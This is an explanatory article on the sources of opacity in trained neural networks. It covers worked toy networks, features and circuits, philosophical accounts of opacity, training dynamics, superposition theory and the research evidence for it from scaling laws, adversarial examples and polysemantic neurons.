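# Why Deep Neural Networks Are Hard to Interpret: Sources of Opacity in Trained Networks

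## What it means to call a trained network opaque

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It does this through many small arithmetical steps, and engineers call the network deep when the steps come in several successive stages. People choose the layout of the steps, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers in them. A large language model has billions of these numbers. Calling a trained network opaque means that anyone with a copy can read every number, but usually nobody can explain what the network has learned from its training data or why it gave one answer and not another, or predict what it will do.

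In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a food-delivery app as an example of ordinary software. The app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, whereas no programmer wrote the steps by which a language model summarises a financial document. Amodei repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Engineers set the conditions, and the internal workings take shape during training.

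### A network small enough to check by hand

The parts are simple. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. In many networks the fixed function just replaces negative sums with zero. Neurons sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. (Most neurons also add a constant, the bias, which the example below leaves out.)

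Take a network with two inputs, a and b, and two neurons, P and Q, between the inputs and the output:

P = max(0, 2a − 2b)

Q = max(0, 4b − 4a)

output = 0.5P + 0.25Q

For the inputs 7 and 3, P is 8, Q is 0 (its sum is −16) and the output is 4. For 2 and 5, P is 0, Q is 12 and the output is 3. Someone who has checked this arithmetic knows all six weights and every activation on both inputs, but could still miss that the network computes the distance between a and b. P is active when a is larger, Q is active when b is larger, and the output weights undo the scaling in P and Q.

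"Distance" explains what the network computes, but it appears nowhere in the weights. A network with 1 and −1 in place of the 2s and 4s, and with both output weights at 1, would give identical answers. If a and b are the temperatures of two rooms, the network computes a temperature gap, but nobody could learn that from the weights alone. A little algebra recovers the explanation from six weights, but nobody can do the algebra for billions, and there may be no single word for what a network that large computes.

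Where do the weights come from? In gradient descent, the usual training method, they start at random values. The network processes an example that comes with the right answer, and a formula called the loss scores the error, for instance as the square of the difference. Calculus then gives a slope for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The list of all the slopes is the gradient. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

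new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Suppose the weight from P to the output is 0.3 instead of 0.5, while the other five already have the values above. On the inputs 7 and 3, the output is 2.4 instead of 4, so the loss is 1.6 squared, or 2.56. The slope for this weight is −2 × 1.6 × 8 = −25.6. With a learning rate of 0.005, the weight rises by 0.128 to 0.428, which alone raises the output to about 3.4. In practice, all the weights change together over a very large number of examples, and engineers then test the network on examples not used in training. Nobody enters the idea of distance at any point, and the network comes to compute it only because weights that do so have a low loss.

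### Features, directions and circuits

Much research on opacity deals with whole layers. For the inputs 7 and 3, the two neurons above have the activations (8, 0), and for 2 and 5 they have (0, 12). Each list of activations gives the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension per neuron.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "a exceeds b" in the small network or "this text is French" in a language model. Its feature direction is the direction in activation space along which the network represents it. In the distance network, these directions coincide with the axes, so P and Q can each be interpreted alone, but this need not be true of other networks. Another two-neuron layer might represent "French" along the direction (0.6, 0.8). If its activations were 3 and 4, the strength of the feature would be 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 ×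 4 = 5. Neither neuron alone would represent "French", and both could also help represent other features.

Early work on image networks studied one neuron at a time, partly following the old doctrine in neuroscience that the single nerve cell is the unit of function (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers then found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated properties, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

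Researchers don't know the feature directions in advance, so they search for them, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would leave most of them unmapped. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model's responses mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

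A circuit is a set of connected units that carry out one identifiable computation. Amodei describes one that operates when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Researchers check what a unit contributes by ablation, which means switching the unit off, or fixing it at its average, and seeing what the network can no longer do. In the distance network, fixing P at zero reduces the output for 7 and 3 from 4 to 0 but leaves the output for 2 and 5 at 3.

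### Opaque to whom, and about what

People also call a system opaque when its owner will not show it to them. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, credit Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of algorithms, with separating three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, a reader's lack of technical training, and the scale and complexity of the system. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque because it is proprietary, and its documentation indicates that complexity is not the cause. Publishing the program would remove that opacity, and a course in statistics might make up for a reader's lack of training. Neither step helps with a large neural network, because its makers already have full access and the relevant training and still find it opaque. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational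 Systems*, makes the same distinction and considers only the opacity that troubles skilled creators and users.

Philosophers divide what these experts do not know into two parts, under several names. Florian Boge distinguishes opacity about what a network learned from opacity about how it learned. Anders Søgaard distinguishes inference-opacity (why does this input lead to this output?) from training-opacity (why did this data lead to these weights?). Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, use the terms prediction opacity and learning opacity. Doboszewski and Elder caution that such distinctions are related but not equivalent, but the distance network illustrates the basic split. Algebra is enough to explain what it computes, without any record of its training. A complete log of the training steps would list many small changes to six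 numbers, but it would not include a description of what the network computes.

Creel distinguishes three levels at which someone can understand a program: the algorithm it follows, how the code carries out that algorithm, and what happened on a particular run with its own hardware and data. The third level matters when, for example, a cosmic ray flips a bit in a balloon-borne telescope, causing an error that nobody could find by reading the code. A neural network involves both a learning algorithm and the learned algorithm that training produces. People wrote the learning algorithm and know how it works. Given the weights and an image, they can also trace every neuron's response through to the final label. In Creel's analysis, they still do not know the learned algorithm, because the trace does not tell them why the network classifies images correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

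### Why the course of training is hard to foresee

Most work on opacity concerns the finished network, but Stein and Raidl study training, which they treat as a complex dynamical system like those in meteorology and ecology. The weights are the system's state, the update rule is its law of motion, and the training data are its environment. Complex systems in nature tend to be sensitive to their starting point, contain feedback, and depend on their surroundings. Stein and Raidl find a counterpart of each property in training.

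The starting point matters because some initial weights leave neurons unable to learn. If both weights into P had started at −2, P's activation would be zero for every pair of positive inputs, all of P's slopes would be zero, and its weights would never change. In realistic networks, the important choice is the random distribution that supplies the initial weights. He and colleagues showed in 2015 that one network learned a classification task when its initial weights came from one bell curve but failed to learn it when they came from another that differed in a single parameter. In a 2010 experiment by Glorot and Bengio, such a choice changed the error on new examples by up to 12%. Stein and Raidl admit that it is arguable whether this is a "small" change with a large effect, but their main point is that researchers can seldom predict even roughly what a given choice will do, so they guess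 and adjust.

The step of 0.128 above is an example of feedback. Its size depended on the error, to which all the active weights contribute, and on P's activation, which depends on the weights into P. The step changes the error, which then changes the next step of the other weights. Stein and Raidl suggest that this mutual dependence may be why theorists have struggled to find a usable formula for the course of training in realistic networks. Researchers instead run experiments and generalise from the results, with the usual risks of loosely defined concepts, experiments that favour the hoped-for result, and findings that other teams cannot reproduce.

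Finally, training depends on the data, including their order. Bengio and colleagues trained a network first on regular shapes (squares, circles and equilateral triangles) and then on more varied ones, and its final accuracy depended on when they made the switch. Koh and Liang imperceptibly altered a single training image, and the retrained network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images, which nobody could have predicted by looking at the data. Stein and Raidl know of no study that has tested whether an explanation of a training phenomenon carries over from one dataset to another.

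Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, since removing these three properties would change how networks learn. They suspect that the search for ways to reduce it, other than building interpretable algorithms from the outset, "might be a pipe dream". That goes further than their evidence. The three properties make it hard to predict how a training run will go, but the network no longer changes once training ends, and researchers can experiment on it repeatedly. An unpredictable process can also have regularities on a larger scale, and Stein and Raidl themselves recommend looking for a coarser level of description at which training becomes simpler.

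### What would count as understanding

The size of the gap depends on what counts as understanding a network. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. The requirement to know the mechanisms matters because one can often predict a system's behaviour from its track record alone. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could rely on opaque machine learning to make images of black holes if other methods independently check the results. If they are right, a network can be trustworthy for a given job while remaining opaque. However, a track record is a poor guide to how a network will behave on inputs unlike those in the record.

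Another standard is whether a person could do the network's work by hand. Creel discusses a version from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who calls a model simulatable if a human can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Large networks fail this test. The distance network passes it, but a person could work through every calculation in that network without noticing the distance. Creel objects that following one path from input to output does not make the whole system transparent.

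Researchers also apply a more modest test to single units, checking whether a person or another model can use a description such as "active on French text" to predict a unit's activations on new text. This test is much easier to run on many units, but it doesn't show what the rest of the network does with each one.

The most demanding standard is a short description that stays correct under intervention. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. The description "P covers the cases where a is larger" correctly predicts the result of the ablation above. "P responds to large values of a" fits both worked examples just as well, but it fails if we hold a at 7 and raise b from 3 to 12, because P drops from 8 to 0. The description also has to be short, because a full list of the weights would pass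 every such test without explaining anything.

Several things could keep a trained network from meeting these standards. A layer may store many features in overlapping directions, so that nobody can interpret its neurons one at a time. The network may have learned a mass of memorised cases, a set of rough rules, or an algorithm no person would have thought of. The task itself may have no short solution, or may require concepts that people do not have. The evidence may fit several explanations equally well, even if we know every number in the network. Observers' tools and categories may also suit the network badly. It matters which of these causes applies, because a better way of separating overlapping features would not help with a task that has no short solution.

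## Superposition: packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions

A layer of 1,000 neurons can have at most 1,000 feature directions at right angles to one another. If the layer represents more features than that, some of the directions must overlap. According to the superposition account, trained networks do this on a large scale, and the overlaps do little harm because most features are absent from most inputs. However, the overlaps make the network harder to interpret, because each neuron then helps represent many features.

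Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of this research, write a layer's activations as a weighted sum with one term per feature:

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here f is the list of feature strengths on one input (zero for an absent feature), wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and W is the table whose columns are these directions. The hidden vector h is the layer's list of m activations, and m is smaller than d, the number of features. To read feature i off the layer, take the inner product of its direction with h (multiply matching coordinates and add up the products, as in the "French" example). If every direction has length 1, the result is

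wᵢ · h = fᵢ + the sum of fⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ) over all other features j

Everything after fᵢ is interference. When feature j has strength 1, it adds a false signal of wᵢ · wⱼ to the readout of feature i. This inner product is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

The total overlap between d feature directions of length 1 in m dimensions, measured as the sum of squared inner products over all ordered pairs of different features, is at least d(d − m)/m. In a space with many dimensions, each individual overlap can still be small, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. An overlap also has no effect while fⱼ is zero. If only a few features are on at once, only a few false signals add up, and a network can filter out false signals that are small.

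### Five features in two dimensions

Take five features, A to E, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The inner product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so neighbouring features (72° apart) have an inner product of 0.31 and all other pairs (144° apart) have −0.81. When only A is on, at strength 1, the readouts are 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D.

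Adding a bias of −0.31 to every readout and then applying a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the false signals. It also lowers A's readout to 0.69. Lengthening the directions to 1.2 and changing the bias to −0.45 brings A's readout back to 1 and keeps the other four at 0. With those settings, however, A at half strength would read 0.28 instead of 0.5.

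The trouble starts when two features are on together:

| Features on | Readouts of A, B, C, D, E | After a bias of −0.31 and a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When the neighbours A and B are both on, the readout recovers them correctly. When A and C are on, it misses both and reports B, which is absent. A more sophisticated readout would not necessarily help, because the directions of A and C add up to a vector that points along B. If features can vary in strength, A and C together produce the same two activations as B alone at strength 0.62, so no readout can distinguish the two cases from those activations alone.

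Representing five features as a pentagon in two dimensions works well only if two or more features are rarely on at once. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, then 95.1% of inputs (0.99⁵) have no feature on and 4.8% (5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴) have exactly one. Only about 0.1% have two or more. If each feature is instead on half the time, about 81% of inputs (26/32) have two or more on, and the pentagon is useless as a code.

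### What the toy models learned

Researchers had speculated about superposition for some years before anyone clearly showed a network learning it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, did so with networks small enough to inspect completely. Nobody has a list of the true features of language or images, so they made up data in which the features were known. Each input was a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number was zero with a fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise fell anywhere between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list through a smaller hidden layer and reconstruct it, using

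h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x is the list of feature values and Wᵀ reads each feature along its own direction, as in the pentagon. The loss was the squared error of each feature times a weight, its importance, which stands for how useful the feature would be in a real task.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on sparsity. When the features were usually on, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four features, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. A network without the ReLU kept only as many features as it had dimensions, choosing the most important ones at every level of sparsity.

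The loss explains the difference. For inputs with a single feature on at full strength, it is a sum of two parts:

- a penalty for each feature i that the network fails to reproduce, Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))²
- a penalty for each false signal that feature i causes in feature j, Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and |wᵢ| is the length of its direction. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss, and Elhage and colleagues show that representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers it. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add no loss as long as only one feature is on at a time, and a negative bias keeps small positive overlaps from adding any either. This is why pairs of features with opposite directions appear first as sparsity rises.

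A feature can therefore be dropped, share a dimension, or have one to itself, depending on importance and sparsity. Suppose a network has one dimension for two features, each of which is independently on with probability p and otherwise off. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance I. If the network drops the second feature, always outputting zero for it, the average loss is I × p. If it stores the two in opposite directions, it errs only when both are on, and then it misses both, so the average loss is (1 + I)p². Sharing therefore gives the lower loss when p is below 50% if the features are equally important, but only when p is below about 9% if the second is a tenth as important as the first. Above that threshold, dropping the less important feature is better. Elhage and colleagues trained ten models at each of many combinations of sparsity and relative importance, and found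 boundaries between the outcomes as sharp as their calculations predicted. They compare these abrupt changes to phase changes in physics.

They also measured how much of a dimension each feature receives:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² ÷ the sum of (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)² over all features j, including i itself

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1. Each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon scores 1/2.5 = 2/5. In models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at such fractions, including 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neat geometry is partly a quirk of the toy model. Features that tend to appear together bend it, for instance, because the network places them at right angles where it has room, and it prefers opposite directions for features that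 never appear together.

In an analysis from the same year, which Shi and colleagues review, Scherlis and colleagues studied the same quantity under the name feature capacity. The layer divides a total capacity of at most m among its features. In their simpler, quadratic model, features of intermediate importance receive a fraction of a dimension only if their values have heavy tails. Specifically, their kurtosis (the average fourth power of the centred value divided by the square of its average square) must exceed 3, the figure for a normal distribution. An on/off feature that is on 1% of the time has a kurtosis of about 98, and one that is on half of the time has a kurtosis of 1. Both models thus link the sharing of dimensions to sparsity, although the quadratic model does not produce the same small polygons.

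In the models above, no single hidden unit has a special role, because rotating the hidden space and adjusting the weights to match gives a network that behaves identically. Elhage and colleagues then added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which does make each unit special, and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When features were on at least half of the time, every neuron represented one feature. When they were on 5 to 8% of the time, the network stored eight features and all five neurons were polysemantic. At 4% or less, each of the ten features corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. Each neuron therefore responded to four unrelated features, although the code was quite orderly when neurons were examined in pairs. These examples are the best of 1,000 training runs each, so a typical run may be messier. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without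 superposition, so finding them does not prove that a network uses it.

### Why the decoder matters

Whether a layer "contains" a feature depends on which decoders are allowed, where a decoder is any procedure that estimates the feature values from h. In the earlier example, two on/off features are stored in opposite directions in one dimension, so h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), and it is wrong only when both features are on. Shi and colleagues calculate that if each feature is on with probability p, this decoder explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% when p is 1%.

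A linear decoder can only rescale h and add a constant. Half of the variation in h comes from f₂, and rescaling cannot separate it from the half that comes from f₁. The best linear estimate of either feature therefore leaves half of that feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

A linear probe, which is a linear decoder fitted to a layer's activations to test whether some property is present, can therefore understate how much information is available to the network. In this example, the next layer can use its own ReLUs to recover the feature almost perfectly, even though the probe's score of one half makes the feature look blurred or half-learned.

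The number of dimensions a larger layer needs depends on the decoder. Suppose that at most k of d features are on at once. In 2026 work that Shi and colleagues summarise, Garg and colleagues considered a single linear map that must read every such combination to within a fixed error. A width of the order of k² × log d is enough, and no design can do much better in the range of k they studied. Sparse optimisation, a more powerful method, uses the fact that few features are on by searching for the feature list with the smallest total strength that would produce the observed h. Candès and colleagues showed in 2006 that it can recover the features exactly from about k × log(d/k) dimensions. With a million features and ten on at once, the two formulas give about 1,400 and 115 dimensions, leaving out constant factors.

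Both figures are far smaller than a million, which is why superposition is plausible. The gap between them also means that an observer with a computer might recover features that the network cannot read in one step, because a layer computes weighted sums and ReLUs and does not run a search. How well this intermediate kind of decoder works depends on the inputs, and Shi and colleagues give no general figure for the width it needs. The guarantee for sparse optimisation also requires well-chosen directions, and spacing them as far apart as possible is not always enough. Three directions at 120° to each other in a plane add up to zero, so no decoder can distinguish "all three on" from "all three off".

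All of these results assume that the feature directions are known. In a trained network, researchers have to find them first, which is harder than reading features along known directions.

### From storing features to computing with them

Networks compute with features as well as store them, so an account of superposition has to cover both. Elhage and colleagues began with the absolute value, which a network can compute exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two neurons per feature. When they trained a network with fewer neurons than that on sparse inputs, it shared neurons between features. In one arrangement they traced, a feature wrongly excited an unrelated output, but another neuron inhibited that output more strongly, and the final ReLU set the negative result to zero.

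Computing with features takes far more neurons than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that take in many on/off features and output N new ones, each of which is the AND of a particular pair of inputs. It derives a lower bound on network size by counting the possible tasks. The same architecture must be able to perform any task of this type given the right weights, so the weights must contain enough information to specify the task. The same N pairs can appear in N! orders, and specifying one of those orders for a million outputs takes about 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, or a square weight matrix for a layer of about 1,500 neurons.

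In general, a network that computes N new features needs at least the order of N log N weights and √(N log N) neurons. Adler and Shavit also built a network that computes them without errors using at most the order of √N × log N neurons, so the bound on neurons is nearly tight. This means n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n new features, although they could store a number that grows exponentially with n. The limit makes interpretation slightly easier, because a full list of the computed features would be very long but would grow only roughly with the number of weights. If it grew exponentially with width, writing it down would be infeasible.

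The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in the family, and one fixed task can need much less. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows this for the task of computing the AND of every pair of inputs at once. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair. In the paper's solution, each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are on. The average activation of all neurons that take input from both A and B then indicates whether both are on. Other active features also activate some of these neurons, but if few features are on, this happens rarely and has little effect on the average. Each neuron contributes to many ANDs, and no neuron represents any one of them.

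The required width grows roughly as the square root of the number of input features when the inputs are themselves in superposition, but only as a power of the logarithm when each input has its own coordinate. These growth rates describe very large networks, however. Shi and colleagues point out that the power is the eighth, and for a million input features, (log₂ 1,000,000)⁸ is about 25 billion. That is fewer than the 500 billion neurons of the obvious solution, but still 25,000 per input feature. The construction shows that such a code is possible, but it gives no useful estimate for a network of realistic size.

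Hänni and colleagues also proved that a suitable linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of features from an untrained layer with random weights, if the layer is wide enough. So a researcher who uses a probe to read "A and B" from a layer may not have found anything that the network learned or uses.

The required width also depends on how success is defined. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) considered d features stored along random directions, with k on at once and a separate unit to read the AND of each pair. When k is small enough compared with d, the stored vector needs a width of c × k × log d. The constant c is 16 if the average number of wrong outputs has to shrink towards zero and each unit's threshold sits halfway between "one on" and "both on". It is 2 if all outputs only have to be correct in nearly every case and the threshold is tuned. The two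 criteria require different widths because outputs that share a feature tend to fail together, so one unlucky case can produce many errors and raise the average even if almost every other case has none. A figure for a layer's capacity therefore means little without a specified task and standard of accuracy.

### Does training find such codes?

Hand-built networks show what weights could do, but training might find something else. The clearest test so far began in 2025, when Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons on a toy task called compressed computation, which was to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A simple solution uses one neuron for each of 50 inputs and ignores the other 50 inputs. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

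Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The inputs passed through a random embedding and also travelled around the hidden layer by a shortcut. Together these changed the task to

target = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a table of small numbers that mixes the other inputs into each target. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network did no better than the simple solution. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it, the advantage disappeared at once. The advantage also grew with the size of M, up to a point. They could not fully explain how the network worked, and a hand-built version based on M alone did not match its loss. Still, the evidence is strong that the network gained by fitting the mixing term, and that it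 was not computing 100 ReLUs.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the mixing and changed the loss from the square of the error to the fourth power of the error. (Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) This change might matter because a higher power penalises the complete neglect of a feature relatively more heavily. For example, if one network has an error of 1 on one feature and 0 on another, and a second network has an error of 0.8 on both, the squares add up to 1 and 1.28, which favours the first network, but the fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, which favours the second.

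With squared error, their network still learned half of the features and ignored the rest. With the error raised to the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, and other powers as low as 2.5 had the same effect. Each feature activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 of these sets. To test whether the sets identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one feature produced onto another feature's neurons. In every pair they tried, the strongest output was then the second feature's. Given the list of sets, a description with three numbers (a weight inside the set, a weight outside it and a scale for the output) came within 13% of the trained network's loss, while the solution that ignores half of the features had a loss 28 times as high.

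This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, and the learned solution resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. Researchers have rarely come this close to fully explaining a superposed network, although some details of the individual weights remain unexplained. But developers do not train language models with a fourth-power loss, and on this task the more common squared error led to the simple solution. On other tasks, Adler and colleagues found signs of one of Adler and Shavit's designs in small networks trained on sparse ANDs, while *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a network trained on the all-pairs task. The solution that training finds seems to depend on the combination of task, architecture and loss, and nobody has a theory that predicts it.

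In deep networks, small errors from interference could also build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues add correction layers to prevent this. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites experiments in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturbed the activations of large language models and found evidence of error correction for specific features. That would fit the theory, but it does not show that the models compute the way the constructions do.

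### Evidence from scaling laws

Toy models can show that superposition is possible and sometimes optimal. To argue that it matters in working networks, researchers have tried to use it to explain known facts about them. One is that the loss of language models falls as a power law as the models grow.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation based on interference. They used a version of the toy model from 2022 in which some features are more common than others, and they controlled the amount of superposition by changing how training shrinks or stretches the directions. With weak superposition, the network represents only the most common features, and the loss is the cost of the missing ones. How fast it falls with width then depends on how quickly features become rare. With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and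 the loss comes from overlaps. Directions spread out evenly in m dimensions have squared inner products of about 1/m, so doubling the width should halve the loss, for a wide range of feature frequencies. (If the frequencies fall off very steeply, the loss falls faster than that.)

They compared this with four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After they subtracted the part of the loss that does not depend on size, the rest fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of it, close to the predicted half. Figures they derived from DeepMind's Chinchilla models gave a power of 0.88 ± 0.06.

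This striking match is weaker evidence than it looks. To compare directions with the theory, Liu and colleagues used the model's tokens, the words and word fragments it reads and writes, as their list of features. For the directions, they used the rows of the output head, the last table of weights, which turns the final activations into a score for each token. A model with more than 50,000 tokens and only a few thousand dimensions must have overlapping rows, whatever else is true of it. The analysis also did not measure the middle layers, where most of the opacity lies.

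Only part of the loss comes from the head. Liu and colleagues suppose that another part comes from processing in the layers. They expect this part to shrink at a similar rate because developers increase depth and width together, but they do not know how it depends on depth. They also could not explain why language models would be in strong superposition without the special training that produced it in most of their toy experiments. Other theories predict a loss that falls as 1/m, for example through the averaging of many noisy units, although Liu and colleagues think these apply to a different regime. A more direct test would be to change the interference in a model while keeping its width fixed, and see whether the loss changes as predicted.

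### Evidence from adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a network to make a mistake. Image classifiers are known to be vulnerable to such changes, and superposition may be one reason. Suppose 100 features each have an overlap of 0.05 with the feature "stop sign". If one of them is active at strength 1, it produces a false signal of 0.05, which a small negative bias removes. An attacker can instead change all 100 by 0.1, with signs chosen so that the effects add up. This change to the feature values has the same overall length as the first (√(100 × 0.1²) = 1), but the false signal is now 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, ten times as large. Sparsity makes such combinations rare in ordinary data, but an attacker can create them deliberately.

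Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed. With changes limited to a tenth of the average input's length, vulnerability more than tripled, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training the models to resist attacks reduced superposition, but removing it altogether required training with changes of 80% of the input's length. The researchers were reluctant to extend the result to real networks, where adversarial examples have good explanations that don't involve superposition.

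As Shi and colleagues describe it, Stevinson and colleagues extended the idea in 2026 by studying a classifier that squeezes its input through a narrow linear layer and then scores each class along its own direction. For such a network, the most damaging small change to the input has an exact formula, which depends on the difference between the directions of the two classes involved. Attacks found by an ordinary search procedure pointed almost the same way as the formula's, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When correlations in the inputs forced separately trained networks into similar arrangements, the share of attacks that carried over from one network to another rose from 5% to 98%. When the layer was as wide as the number of classes, the directions settled at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

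That last experiment comes close to showing that the effect vanishes when the suspected cause is removed, but it does this by widening the layer, which changes the network's capacity as well as the overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability in networks that are short of space, and leave open whether it is necessary. They also studied vision transformers, a common type of image network, trained on small photographs. The narrower the layer, the more closely the pattern of successful attacks followed the interference between classes. This is a correlation, and it again uses the output classes as the features, so it does not show what the middle layers store.

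Gorton and Lewis argued in 2025 that superposition may be a main cause of adversarial examples in general. In their toy models, the number of features per dimension had a correlation of about 0.99 with vulnerability, and it fell when they trained the models to resist attacks. They did not know which features to count in ResNet18, a real image network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which reconstructed the activations of more robust networks with less error. Less superposition in robust networks would explain this result, but activations could be easier to reconstruct for other reasons, which Gorton and Lewis did not rule out. Bereska and colleagues used sparse autoencoders in a different way, to estimate the number of features, and found that it sometimes rose as networks became more robust. At least one of these measures is therefore not a reliable count of the features a network stores.

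Superposition was first proposed to explain why so many neurons are polysemantic. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of this polysemanticity superposition causes in a trained network, as opposed to other possible causes. To demonstrate superposition in a middle layer, researchers would have to identify more features than the layer has dimensions and show that a single decoder can read them all. This was easy in toy models because the experimenters chose the features themselves. In a language model, researchers have to estimate the features, usually with sparse autoencoders, which can produce convincing features that the network does not use.

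## Other reasons why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic for reasons unrelated to a shortage of space, so a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. The online essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* complains that many researchers and funders treat the two as the same thing. The difference matters in practice because widening a layer relieves a shortage of space but may do little about the other causes.

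### Features that lie at an angle to the neurons

A layer with two neurons can store two features, each along one neuron's axis. If both feature directions are rotated by 45°, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), both neurons respond to both features, so anyone who examined them one at a time would call them polysemantic. But the two directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. When both features are on at strength 1, the activations are (0, 1.41) and each readout is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, the correct value. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue that superposition should be defined by the angles between feature directions, which a rotation doesn't change, rather than by how neurons respond.

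The effect is more confusing in a wide layer. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, a random feature direction has coordinates about 0.03 in size, so nearly every neuron responds slightly to every feature.

Whether training leaves features at such angles depends on whether the layer has a privileged basis, which means that the architecture or the training procedure treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. If activations only pass through weighted sums on their way in and out of a layer, it has none. As with the first toy models, a rotation makes no difference to its behaviour, so there is no reason to expect features to line up with the axes. The residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is roughly like this. It is a running list of activations that each layer reads through one table of weights and adds to through another. (Only roughly, because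 steps such as layer normalisation can favour some axes.)

A ReLU creates a privileged basis because it acts on each neuron separately. In the rotated example, the second feature alone produces the sums −0.71 and 0.71. A ReLU changes these to 0 and 0.71, and both features then read 0.5, although the first is absent. The ReLU would not have caused this error if the features had been stored along the axes. The hidden layers inside a transformer's blocks, where researchers usually study polysemantic neurons, also apply a function to each neuron separately. Some penalties used in training create a privileged basis too. A penalty on the sum of the absolute activations is 1 for a feature stored along an axis and 1.41 for the same feature at 45°, whereas a penalty on the sum of the squares is 1 for both.

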